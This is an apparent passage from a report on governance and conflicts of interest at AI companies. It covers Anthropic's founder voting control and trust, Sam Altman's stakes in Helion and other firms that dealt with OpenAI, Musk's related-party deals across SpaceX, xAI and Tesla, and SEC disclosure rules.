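The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares would make these incentives worse, because they would keep control while bearing less of any loss. A joint stake of 2% gives a factor of 49. If all seven kept only the minimum needed to stay in the LLC, the factor would be about 500. This is probably too pessimistic about people who give away billions of dollars, since a fall in the stock's value would still matter to them if they care what the charities can do with it.

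The model leaves out several restraints on a controller. It omits the law, under which a controlling stockholder owes duties to the other holders and can be sued over a self-interested deal. It also assumes that the controller chooses the project, but at Anthropic the board oversees management and the trust elects most of the board. Finally, a scandal can cost a founder far more than a crooked deal brings in. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost each founder about $200 million at the offer price, twice the private gain in the example.

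The model also defines a "worse" project as one with less value for the company and its controller, leaving out effects on anyone else. A founder who delays a dangerous AI model at the shareholders' expense gets a private benefit, the satisfaction of having done the right thing, which the formula counts the same way as money from a crooked contract. A founder with control but a small stake bears less of the loss from either choice.

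### Control at the other labs

| Controller | Share of the company | Source of control | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders together | About 10% before the IPO | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | 9 |
| Anthropic's LTBT | None | Elects four of seven directors | No limit |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025 | Appoints and can replace all directors | About 3 |
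| Elon Musk at SpaceX | 48.4%, or about 39% without shares that have not vested | Shares with ten votes each | 1.1 to 1.6 |

The trust owns no economic stake in Anthropic, so its trustees lose no money through it when the company loses value. The formula therefore puts no limit on the damage a self-interested trustee would accept. The design depends on trustees having nothing to gain privately from the company's decisions, so any outside financial interest is more serious for a trustee than for an ordinary shareholder.

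The OpenAI Foundation has a larger stake than Anthropic's founders and more complete control over the board. It is a charity, so any extra benefit it gets should go to its charitable purpose and not to a person. The danger comes from the individuals who act for it, because its board and the company's board overlapped almost completely at the start. State attorneys general have some say, because OpenAI agreed on the 2025 structure with them. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation in an IPO and OpenAI then asked them to modify the agreement.

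Musk would bear far more of any loss at SpaceX than Anthropic's founders would at their company, but his share of the votes still exceeds his share of the ownership. The 302 million performance shares that replaced his xAI award carry about 3 billion votes before they vest. Getting as many votes through ordinary shares would have cost an investor about $408 billion at the offer price. No trust or charity elects SpaceX's directors, so there is no separate body to resist him. His low factor doesn't rule out a damaging deal, because the damage a controller will accept also depends on the size of the private benefit, and Musk's large interests in other companies could make his benefit from a single deal very large.

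### The case for founder control

Anthropic planned the extra votes to help protect its founders from outside shareholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Public shareholders can push a company to pursue quick profits and can replace directors who refuse. A lab may need to delay a model that would make its shareholders money on average but put outsiders at risk, and its leaders are freer to delay it if shareholders can't remove them. In its filing, Anthropic describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

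Control also protects the company from a hostile takeover. Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, and it has planned for the time after the founders. Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size. KSL notes that companies once commonly used staggered boards to fend off hostile buyers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. Most large American companies now elect every director each year.

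Protecting the company from investor pressure is a sound reason for founder control, but it justifies less power than the founders have. The trust already shields four of the seven board seats from investors, so the founders' votes add protection mainly in elections for the other three seats and in votes on general shareholder proposals. A better reason for letting the founders, with the employees' help, overrule the trust is that trustees choose their own successors and could make serious mistakes, which someone needs to be able to correct. But the founders are an awkward choice, because they own about $140 billion of stock and would profit from many of the decisions the trust exists to check.

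Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The returns of other dual-class technology companies are encouraging for investors. Since 1980, these companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

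These returns don't show that founder control caused the success. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control because investors are eager to buy in anyway. Returns also depend on the price investors paid. If they expect a founder to take private benefits, they pay less for the shares and can still earn a good return later. Three years is also a short time to judge a structure meant to last for decades. Over those decades, Anthropic's founders intend to give away most of their shares and keep their votes.

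## Executives' stakes in companies that deal with the lab

An executive can profit from a lab's decisions without owning any of the lab, by owning part of a company that does business with it. When a contract with the lab raises that company's value, the executive's stake is worth more too.

Suppose a lab signs a long contract to buy electricity at the market price from a small power company, which makes $300 million in extra profit as a result. An executive of the lab who owns 20% of the power company is $60 million better off. The lab has paid a fair price and lost nothing, but the executive had a financial reason to prefer this supplier to an equally good or even slightly better one.

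When a deal does cost the lab something, the result for the executive depends on both holdings:

executive's gain = *s* × (other company's gain) − *a* × (lab's loss)

Here *s* is the executive's share of the other company and *a* is their share of the lab. Someone with 20% of the supplier and 1.4% of the lab profits from a deal unless the lab loses more than 14 times what the supplier gains. Someone with shares in the supplier but none in the lab profits however much the lab loses. Altman is close to that position, since he has no direct equity in OpenAI. His lack of a stake removes one restraint on this kind of deal, even though it looks like a sign that he is disinterested.

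A lab can raise the paper value of an executive's stake in a company even faster by investing in the company than by buying from it. Investors usually value a private company by multiplying the latest price paid for a share by the total number of shares. A lab that buys 1% of a startup at a high price therefore raises the paper value of the other 99%.

### Altman's stake in Helion

Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, a portfolio comparable in size to a large venture capital firm's, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, his lawyer showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had held stakes. The largest stake was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, according to The Star's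 *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, in which light atoms join together and release energy. Nobody has yet shown that a fusion plant can be commercially viable. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and in 2021 put $375 million of his own money into a $500 million funding round, as GeekWire reports. He testified that he owned roughly a third of the company.

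Altman made that investment before ChatGPT existed and before OpenAI had any agreement with Helion. The conflict grew as AI companies began to need enormous amounts of electricity. Altman acknowledged in court that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and that he did so while he chaired Helion's board. Even a decision to buy power from another company could affect him, because Helion might lose a customer.

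Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion as part of a funding round of about $1 billion. According to Business Today, the deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Helion was behind on its commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough and was running low on cash. OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work, and OpenAI declined to invest.

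The effect on Altman's wealth can be estimated from three assumptions. The first is that he owned about 30.6% of Helion, the share implied by his $1.65 billion stake at the end of 2025 and the company's last valuation of $5.4 billion. The second is that the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, leaving $34 billion for the existing shares. The third is that he neither bought nor sold shares.

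| Event | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Court disclosure for the end of 2025 | $5.4 billion, from January 2025 | $1.65 billion |
| Proposed round with OpenAI's money | $35 billion | About $10.4 billion |
| Round that Helion closed in June 2026 | $15.5 billion | About $4.6 billion |

On these assumptions, the proposal would have added about $8.7 billion to the paper value of Altman's stake, or more than $17 for each dollar OpenAI invested. If he owned exactly a third of Helion, the gain would have been about $9.5 billion. Forbes estimated his total wealth at $4 billion, according to The Star.

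Most of that gain would have existed only on paper, because Altman couldn't have sold a third of Helion at the price a few investors had paid for 3% of it. A better measure of what OpenAI stood to lose is how much it would have overpaid. If Helion was worth $15 billion before the new money, close to the value investors gave it in June 2026, OpenAI would have paid $500 million for 1.4% of a $16 billion company, a stake worth about $230 million. OpenAI would have lost about $270 million, and the round's other investors about the same. Altman's share of the total overpayment would have been about $170 million, far less than $8.7 billion but still a large gain at his employer's expense.

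Shareholders can also use paper wealth without selling their shares. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan and used the money for further investments, Business Today reports. A higher valuation generally lets a shareholder borrow more. It also lets the startup raise the same amount in its next round by selling a smaller stake.

The fair value of an unproven fusion company is very uncertain, so $35 billion was not necessarily too high. OpenAI's money and business would have made Helion more likely to survive, and so more valuable. But Helion was short of cash and behind schedule, so its own progress makes a sixfold rise hard to explain. The person who proposed the price had more to gain from a high valuation than anyone else at OpenAI.

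Altman also asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Such a request costs OpenAI no money directly, but an investor that wants good relations with a lab has a reason to agree to its chief executive's private requests, and the lab may later feel obliged to return the favour.

### The electricity agreements and Helion's later valuation

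OpenAI declined to invest but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Business Today compares this to the output of roughly 25 Hoover Dams. According to Latitude Media, Helion is expected to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts under a 2023 contract, a thousandth of OpenAI's maximum.

Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and he described a 2024 agreement between them as a way to have the opportunity to do so later. He knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but said he wasn't familiar with its details. It makes sense for a lab to hold a right to buy power if the right costs little, because the lab can ignore it if the technology fails. But an unused right can still help Helion, which cited the contract in conversations with prospective investors.

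*Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. On the assumptions above, that round raised the paper value of Altman's stake by nearly $3 billion. Mathur also reports that Helion's test machine had used fusion fuel and reached temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius, and that demand for electricity from data centres was surging. OpenAI's contract may have contributed to the increase, but so may these two developments, and the valuation alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

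Thrive Capital, which Business Today describes as closely associated with Altman, led the round. Other investors joined later. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the round had grown to $500 million by September despite doubts about whether Helion could meet its deadline for Microsoft. In October Helion was seeking up to $175 million from the US government, which would take a minority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*.

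Altman says he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had stepped out of the Helion discussions and called him "transparent", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, which Helion said would let the two companies explore future partnerships. He kept his shares, so he still had a financial interest in any such partnerships.

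OpenAI's refusal to invest is good evidence that its staff and directors could turn down a deal their chief executive wanted. But some employees avoided an internal channel for discussing the proposal because they worried that their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Reddit, Cerebras, Retro Biosciences and Stoke Space

Unlike with Helion, Altman himself took part in negotiating OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit. His Reddit stake was worth over $600 million on the day the company went public in 2024, according to GMT8 Press, and he had sold it by the end of 2025. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman about negotiating the deal while he held such a large stake in Reddit.

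Altman answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board asked him to take part because he had the most context, GeekWire reports. That explains why OpenAI needed a deal and how he became involved, but he still had a conflict of interest. As OpenAI's negotiator he should have wanted a low price, while as a Reddit shareholder he stood to gain from a high one. At the listing-day value of his stake, each 1% rise in Reddit's share price was worth about $6 million to him. He could have briefed another negotiator and stayed out of the bargaining.

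Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is also on the list of Altman's holdings shown at the trial. It received a $10 billion contract to supply computing power, according to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*. The list shows that Altman owned part of a supplier, but not that he chose the supplier or helped negotiate the contract. A contract that large could greatly affect a chip company's value. If investors valued Cerebras $1 billion higher because of it, a 1% stake would be worth $10 million more.

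Altman's stake in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing, was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. Retro has a partnership with OpenAI. A partnership can enrich a startup's owners even if the lab pays the startup nothing, because the startup may gain access to the lab's researchers or technology, and other investors may treat the partnership as a sign of quality. These benefits are harder for a board to value than a cash payment. The stake gives Altman a financial interest in the partnership, but it is not by itself evidence that he arranged the partnership or that its terms favoured Retro.

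A larger holding also does not necessarily mean a larger conflict. Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe, which processes online payments, was worth more than twice his stake in Retro. But Stripe has so many customers that one contract with OpenAI probably makes little difference to its value. A research partnership with OpenAI could affect the value of a small drug company much more.

In the summer of 2025, Altman proposed to the rocket maker Stoke Space that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake, according to Business Today. The pitch included building data centres in space. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office (a firm that manages a family's investments). A buyer usually has to pay more than the current value of a company's shares to acquire the whole company, so Hydrazine would probably have gained from a takeover.

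People close to OpenAI later told the Journal that the talks were no longer active. Altman called space-based data centres "ridiculous" in February 2026, which surprised some people involved in the negotiations. No takeover followed, so OpenAI lost nothing on a deal, but the episode shows why a conflict policy has to cover a spouse's investments as well as an executive's own.

Altman can also have divided loyalties without owning shares. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. Altman helped start Merge and sits on its board, so he might favour it even though he holds no equity in it.

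Such conflicts of interest are common among technology investors. Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer, told Latitude Media in November 2023 that they were "a very big problem in Silicon Valley". Founders often invest in each other's companies, and a lab that refused to deal with any business its leaders had backed would lose some good suppliers. Altman's case is unusual because he has so many holdings and OpenAI now buys so much.

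### What the 2023 board could not judge

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Business Today reports that directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments. Some who voted to remove him felt that, without proper disclosure, they couldn't assess how he might gain personally from deals he was making for OpenAI.

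They complained about missing information, which they could object to without believing that Altman had made a corrupt deal. A board can't keep someone out of a decision, or ask for an independent check on a price, if it doesn't know that the person has an interest. Altman had hundreds of holdings, so almost any new supplier might be a company he had a stake in.

Sources disagree on how much this complaint contributed to the dismissal. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026), a committee of the US Congress, wrote that the board first asked him to step down because of it. The committee cites the Journal investigation that Business Today summarises, but Business Today describes the investments as one source of unease and doesn't call them the cause. At the time of the firing, Latitude Media thought the investments probably weren't the reason.

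The new board introduced stricter conflict rules and an audit committee to review directors' and officers' interests, though OpenAI did not publish the details. Taylor's description of Altman as transparent is some evidence about this later period, but it is little evidence of what the earlier directors knew, because Taylor joined the board only after they had dismissed Altman.

### Brockman's share of Altman's family fund

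If a chief executive with a conflict of interest recuses himself from a decision, colleagues have to make it. In the bakery example, the director who owned the garage left the room while the other two checked its prices. Her absence would have protected the bakery much less if one of them had also owned part of the garage or owed part of his wealth to her.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman backed, according to the House committee's letter, which relies on disclosures in the Musk case. Mathur names both men as backers of Helion. Brockman could therefore gain from a Helion deal even if Altman took no part in approving it. If the fund is the same family office that invested in Stoke, an OpenAI takeover of Stoke could also have benefited Brockman.

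Brockman's much larger stake in OpenAI gives him an opposing incentive. If he owned 1% of the fund and a bad deal added $500 million to the value of its investments, he would gain $5 million. But he owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, so he would lose money overall if the deal cost OpenAI more than about $143 million. Financially, he has a good reason to stop an expensive favour to Altman, but less reason to stop a cheaper one.

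The financial calculation leaves out the personal relationship. Someone who owns part of a colleague's family fund depends on that colleague's investment decisions and may be reluctant to accuse them of self-dealing. Other employees may also doubt that the president would give a complaint about the chief executive a fair hearing. Brockman's stake can therefore make him a weaker check on the chief executive even if he never changes a decision for money.

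### Musk on both sides of a merger

Altman's conflicts arise because he owns part of a company that deals with the one he runs, while Musk has often run both companies in a deal. Two mergers and an investment tied X, xAI, Tesla and SpaceX more closely together in less than a year.

In March 2025 xAI bought X with its own shares. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, also with shares. That merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company.

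The split matters because it can move value from one group of shareholders to the other. Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI was worth only $150 billion. The combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and the fifth that went to xAI's owners would be worth $230 billion. They would have gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's earlier shareholders. If xAI was worth more than $250 billion, the transfer would have gone in the other direction.

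The price's effect on someone who owns part of both companies depends on the difference between their percentage stakes. If Musk had owned 45% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI, he would have lost $36 billion on his SpaceX stake and gained $40 billion on his xAI stake, for a net gain of $4 billion. If he had owned the same percentage of each, the price would have made no difference to him, but it would still have mattered to investors who owned shares in only one of them.

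Musk was a stockholder, director and officer of both X and xAI before the mergers, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. He also controlled SpaceX, so he could have blocked either merger. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy under which its audit committee would review deals with insiders, but only in connection with its June 2026 listing, four months after it bought xAI.

The second merger also affected Musk's pay, because SpaceX took over the share award that xAI had granted him ten weeks earlier. He therefore had an interest in the merger's terms beyond the value of the shares he already held.

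Tesla, a separate public company with many outside shareholders, held a non-binding shareholder vote on investing in xAI at its annual meeting in November 2025. The proposal received more votes for than against, but abstentions kept it short of a majority. Tesla invested anyway, and said it did so on the same terms as other investors in the round. Tesla shareholders have separately sued Musk for starting xAI outside Tesla.

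By May 2026 Tesla held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, worth about $2.56 billion at SpaceX's public offering price in June. Tesla's shareholders had gained more than a quarter on the $2 billion investment in about five months. SpaceX's earlier shareholders also gained. The February merger had valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and the offering price valued it at about $1.77 trillion, including about $75 billion of new money.

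The companies have a business case for combining. SpaceX wants to put AI data centres in orbit, xAI needs computing power and money, and Tesla makes batteries and is building a factory for solar equipment. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reports that the factory is meant to supply SpaceX's planned data centres. *SpaceX Filing Reveals How Elon Musk’s Companies Pay Each Other* (2026) notes that connected companies often do business together and describe those dealings when they plan to go public.

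The rise in value suggests that everyone gained, but it doesn't show that the merger divided the gains fairly. A shareholder whose stake rose by 30% may still have lost out if a fair price would have given them 40%. To determine whether the division was fair, someone would have to value SpaceX and xAI separately as they stood before the merger.

### What Musk's companies buy from each other

SpaceX reported the following payments to companies and people connected with its leaders. The xAI figures include purchases made before SpaceX owned it.

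| Payment | Who has an interest | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's leases of computing equipment from Valor | Antonio Gracias, SpaceX director | $885 million | $1,917 million |
| xAI's purchases from Tesla | Musk | $506 million | $303 million |
| SpaceX's purchases from Tesla | Musk | $147 million | $4 million |
| Security services from Musk's own company | Musk | $4 million | $2 million |
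| Aircraft maintenance by a Musk affiliate | Musk | $3 million | $3 million |
| xAI's rent for a property Musk owns | Musk | $2 million | $1 million |
| Use of an aircraft that two executives own | Gwynne Shotwell and Bret Johnsen | $3 million | $1 million |

Most of the money that went to Tesla paid for Megapacks, the large batteries that steady the power supply at xAI's data centres. xAI bought $269 million worth of them in April 2026 alone. SpaceX also bought Tesla's Cybertruck pickups, and Cybertruck registrations would probably have fallen without those purchases. Sales between related companies can make a product look more popular with outside customers than it is.

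In its filing, SpaceX describes its standard Tesla agreements as "no less favorable to SpaceX" than those available from unrelated companies. This assures SpaceX's investors that it isn't paying too much, but it doesn't protect Tesla's investors if Tesla charges too little. Tesla's investors have more reason to worry because Musk owned about 20% of Tesla and between 39% and 48% of SpaceX, depending on whether one counts his unvested shares. If Tesla charges SpaceX a dollar too little, he loses about 20 cents through Tesla and gains at least 39 cents through SpaceX.

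The prices Tesla charges SpaceX and xAI for batteries and trucks are unlikely to influence Musk much, though, because the amounts are small compared with his wealth. If Tesla had undercharged the two companies by 10% on everything they bought in 2025, it would have lost about $65 million, and Musk would have gained between $12 million and $18 million overall. His SpaceX stake was worth about $907 billion in August.

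Decisions about which company gets a new business involve much more money. Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Musk, have announced two joint projects, a chip factory called Terafab and an AI software project called Macrohard. Electrek (2026) notes that SpaceX's May filing described both as in "very early stages", with no binding commitments and no agreement on financial terms or intellectual property. Whoever settles those terms will decide how much of any future profit goes to each company's shareholders.

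The largest payments in the table go to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that Musk doesn't run. Its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, has been a SpaceX director since 2010. Three leases commit xAI to pay Valor about $20.2 billion over their terms, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Business Reporter puts the related debt at about $9 billion at the end of March 2026. The Star reports that accounting rules treat some of the leases as "failed sale-leaseback" arrangements. In an ordinary sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and then rents it from the buyer. If the sale doesn't meet the accounting tests, the company must record the money it received as a loan.

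Funds connected to Valor owned 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares before the listing, or about 4% of all its shares. An extra dollar of rent therefore costs them about four cents as shareholders, while Valor collects the whole dollar as the equipment's owner. Leasing also let xAI use expensive chips without paying for them all at once. Whether the rent was fair depends on what Valor paid for the equipment, how long each lease runs and what other lenders would have charged.

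Gracias also sits on the boards of two other Musk companies, Neuralink and The Boring Company. SpaceX expected to put him on the committee that helps decide its executives' pay, including Musk's. Because his firm collects billions of dollars from a company that Musk controls, Gracias has a reason to stay on good terms with Musk when Musk's pay comes up for review. Brockman's share of Altman's family fund raises the same problem.

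### Other executives at SpaceX and Anthropic

The dealings SpaceX reports for its other top executives are much smaller than a private stake worth more than a billion dollars in a possible supplier. Gwynne Shotwell, the president, and Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, own an aircraft together for personal use. SpaceX sometimes uses it for business trips when its own aircraft are unavailable. The owners charge no leasing fee, but SpaceX pays for the crew, maintenance and operation, which cost about $3 million in 2025.

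The contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus give only limited evidence. Rijo lists 14 material contracts, including pay plans, two office leases, a credit agreement, a chip lease and the two charity proxies that Dario Amodei holds. None of the listed categories appears to be a purchase from an executive's private business. But such a list can't rule out smaller deals or executives' private stakes in ordinary suppliers.

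The largest overlaps in Rijo's account involve companies, not individual executives. Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic and supply it, and Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt, normally at 9% interest, instead of cash rent for chips. These arrangements give the suppliers influence over the lab and a reason to want it to keep growing. An Anthropic executive would have a conflict like Altman's only if they also personally held a large stake in one of those suppliers.

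## What has to be disclosed, and how these holdings became known

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public Greg Brockman's stake in the company and much of Sam Altman's portfolio. The Anthropic founders' shareholdings became public because Anthropic wanted to sell shares on a stock exchange. Until then, neither lab had to tell outsiders much about its leaders' wealth. US rules require different disclosures to a company's board, to the tax authority and to investors.

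### What the board should learn

Companies usually have each director and senior officer fill in a yearly questionnaire about outside jobs, board seats, investments and relatives' business interests. Between questionnaires, a conflict policy normally requires anyone with an interest in a proposed deal to tell the board before it decides.

The lab needs the second step because questionnaires go out of date. Suppose an executive returns one in January and buys 5% of a chip startup in March, and the lab starts negotiating with that startup in June. Unless the executive reports the stake, the directors won't learn of it until the following January. Someone also has to compare the answers with the lab's list of suppliers, which is hard when one executive has hundreds of holdings and owns some of them through funds.

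Outsiders don't see these questionnaires. The closest public record is Form 990, the annual tax return of most US charities. On it, a charity reports whether it has a written conflict policy, whether its leaders must disclose their interests every year, and whether it monitors compliance. It can answer yes to all three questions without naming any conflicts.

### What a charity's tax return shows

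A charity must show its Form 990 to anyone who asks. Schedule J breaks down the pay of the charity's leaders and best-paid staff, generally those who received more than $150,000 from the charity and related organisations. Schedule L lists loans, grants and business deals with insiders, along with any excess benefit transactions, in which an insider receives more than they give in return.

OpenAI's tax returns show that the charity paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016, and that Altman received $76,001 in 2023.

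The returns don't reliably show how rich OpenAI's leaders became, though. The IRS generally doesn't treat the grant of a profit interest as taxable pay, so such a grant may add nothing to the reported figure. Later growth in a stake's value isn't pay either, so a stake can grow from almost nothing to $30 billion without changing the salary reported on any return.

Schedule L also has gaps, so a correctly completed return could omit OpenAI's electricity agreement with Helion, the fusion company. For business deals, the schedule generally treats another company as an insider only if the charity's leaders and their families together own more than 35% of it. Altman owned roughly a third of Helion, just under that threshold. Brockman backed Helion too, so their combined stake could have exceeded it, but the size of his holding isn't public. The schedule covers deals with the charity itself, but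 OpenAI makes most of its commercial contracts through its for-profit arm.

The information also arrives late. With an extension, a charity that uses the calendar year can file as late as mid-November of the following year, so the public might not learn of a deal made in January 2025 until November 2026.

### What investors learn before and after a listing

Securities law forbids private companies from misleading people who buy their shares, but it generally doesn't require them to publish their leaders' pay, holdings or deals, so investors negotiate for information. A fund that invests $1 billion can insist on seeing a list of insider deals, while an employee with a few options usually can't.

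The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has a set of disclosure rules called Regulation S-K. Listed companies must follow them, and so must a company preparing the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Three of the rules cover leaders' financial interests.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Item 402 | Pay of directors, the chief executive, the finance chief and at least three other top executives | Pay of other staff, however large |
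| Item 403 | Shares in the company held by its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5% | The same people's shares in other companies |
| Item 404 | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive, large shareholder or close relative has a material interest | Deals the company turned down, and many deals with businesses in which insiders own less than 10% |

Smaller companies can follow a lighter version of Item 402. According to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*, any company with revenue above $1.25 billion must follow the full version, even when it first lists. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic did not check the box for "emerging growth company", a status that would qualify it for lighter rules, on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration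 Statement* (2026).

Item 403 counts the shares a person can vote or sell and those they could acquire within 60 days, so the total can differ from the person's wealth. The filing lists Dario Amodei with 245 million shares, but Lichtenberg notes that this includes 4.6 million he only votes by proxy for charities. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse.

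Item 404 is the rule most likely to expose a conflict like Altman's. A prospectus generally has to cover insider deals from the last three financial years, so one using OpenAI's 2026 accounts would go back to January 2024. That period includes OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion and its data deal with Reddit. OpenAI would probably have to disclose the Helion agreement if it involved more than $120,000, because Altman owned far more than 10% of Helion. It could argue for leaving out the Reddit deal, because a stake below 10% doesn't by itself count as a material interest. Altman held just under 9% of Reddit when it listed.

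OpenAI would not have to disclose Altman's proposal that it invest $500 million in Helion, because OpenAI turned it down. The public knows of the proposal only through journalists, even though it is better evidence of how a conflict can influence an executive than most completed contracts are.

After listing, the company updates its disclosures every year. Directors, senior officers and anyone who holds more than 10% of its shares must report most trades in those shares within two business days.

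### The changes the SEC has proposed

All three rules were still in force in early December 2026, but the SEC wants to cut them back. On November 13 it proposed limiting Item 402 in most cases to the chief executive and chief financial officer. The SEC (2026) also proposed raising the threshold for reporting an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000 a year. Under the proposed threshold, a company could leave out $140,000 in private flights if the executive had no other perks.

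The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), if the SEC adopted the rules in 2027, companies could first use them in 2028. A lab that went public in 2027 would still have to follow the current rules.

At the AI companies, the change would mostly affect what the public learns about their presidents. Anthropic would no longer have to report Daniela Amodei's pay, SpaceX would no longer have to report Gwynne Shotwell's, and OpenAI would not have to report Brockman's after a listing. Most of their new shares and options would still appear in the reports that senior officers file on their own trades, but the companies would not have to say what those grants were worth or why they made them. Morrison Foerster expects that investors may ask for continued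 disclosure about a highly paid president.

The SEC has some reason to simplify the rules. At a 2025 discussion, investors supported the current rules more than companies did, but many investors said they struggled to follow a share award from grant to payout. The proposal adds a table showing the status of each award, which could help readers understand performance awards like Musk's. It would serve investors better if it kept company presidents among the executives it covers.

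The SEC's proposed rule, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), also lists Items 403 and 404 among the provisions it would amend. Earlier that year, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested raising the $120,000 threshold for disclosing insider deals, as Katten's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Describes Various Areas for Disclosure Reform* reports. Even with a $1 million threshold, the largest conflicts at AI companies would still be disclosed, because they involve payments of many millions or billions of dollars. The exception for stakes below 10% is a bigger gap, since a 9% stake in a large supplier can be worth a great deal of money.

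A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 would reduce pay disclosure for companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion, according to *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (Kesner and Weinstein, 2026). Most listed companies would qualify, but Anthropic and SpaceX are far too large.

### How each leader's holdings came out

| Leader | Known earlier | What brought out more | What it added |
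|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | No official figure for his OpenAI stake | Musk's lawsuit, May 2026 | A stake of nearly $30 billion, part of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups Altman backed |
| Sam Altman | No direct OpenAI equity, a $375 million investment in Helion and a large stake in Reddit | Musk's lawsuit, May 2026 | About a third of Helion, and more than $2 billion in companies that dealt with OpenAI |
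| Anthropic's seven founders | Outside estimates | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | About 232 million to 244 million shares each |
| Elon Musk | Outside estimates of his SpaceX stake | SpaceX's prospectus, 2026 | His exact holdings, share awards and dealings between his companies |

Some of this was already public. Helion announced Altman's investment in 2021, and The Wall Street Journal described his portfolio in 2024. The trial added sworn testimony and figures for individual holdings, which are harder to dispute than a newspaper's estimate.

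A lawsuit is an unreliable way to learn about conflicts, because the evidence covers only what the two sides ask for. Musk had a reason to look for anything that made OpenAI's leaders seem greedy. If he had settled before the trial, Brockman's stake might have stayed undisclosed until OpenAI went public. Figures disclosed in a lawsuit also go out of date. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, up from $852 billion at the time of the trial. If Brockman still owned about 3.5%, his stake would have been worth about $44 billion, but OpenAI had no duty to publish a new figure.

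A prospectus is more consistent, because the company must answer the same questions about each director and top executive. But its ownership table covers only shares in the company itself. Unlike Altman, Anthropic's founders have not had to list their outside investments in open court. The public record shows far fewer outside interests for them, perhaps partly because they have been examined less closely.

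### Altman's statements about equity

In May 2023 a US senator asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Later that year OpenAI specified on its website that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment before he worked at OpenAI full-time. He has since said that he also once had an interest through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and that he sold that interest. In court in 2026 he confirmed the Y Combinator interest.

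His answer to the senator was therefore too broad, but the later phrase "no direct equity" fits what is known. The Y Combinator interest may have been small in 2023, though a small early investment in OpenAI could be worth much more now. Altman said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had taken no shares mainly because most board members had to have no financial stake. His explanation matches OpenAI's 2019 conflict rule.

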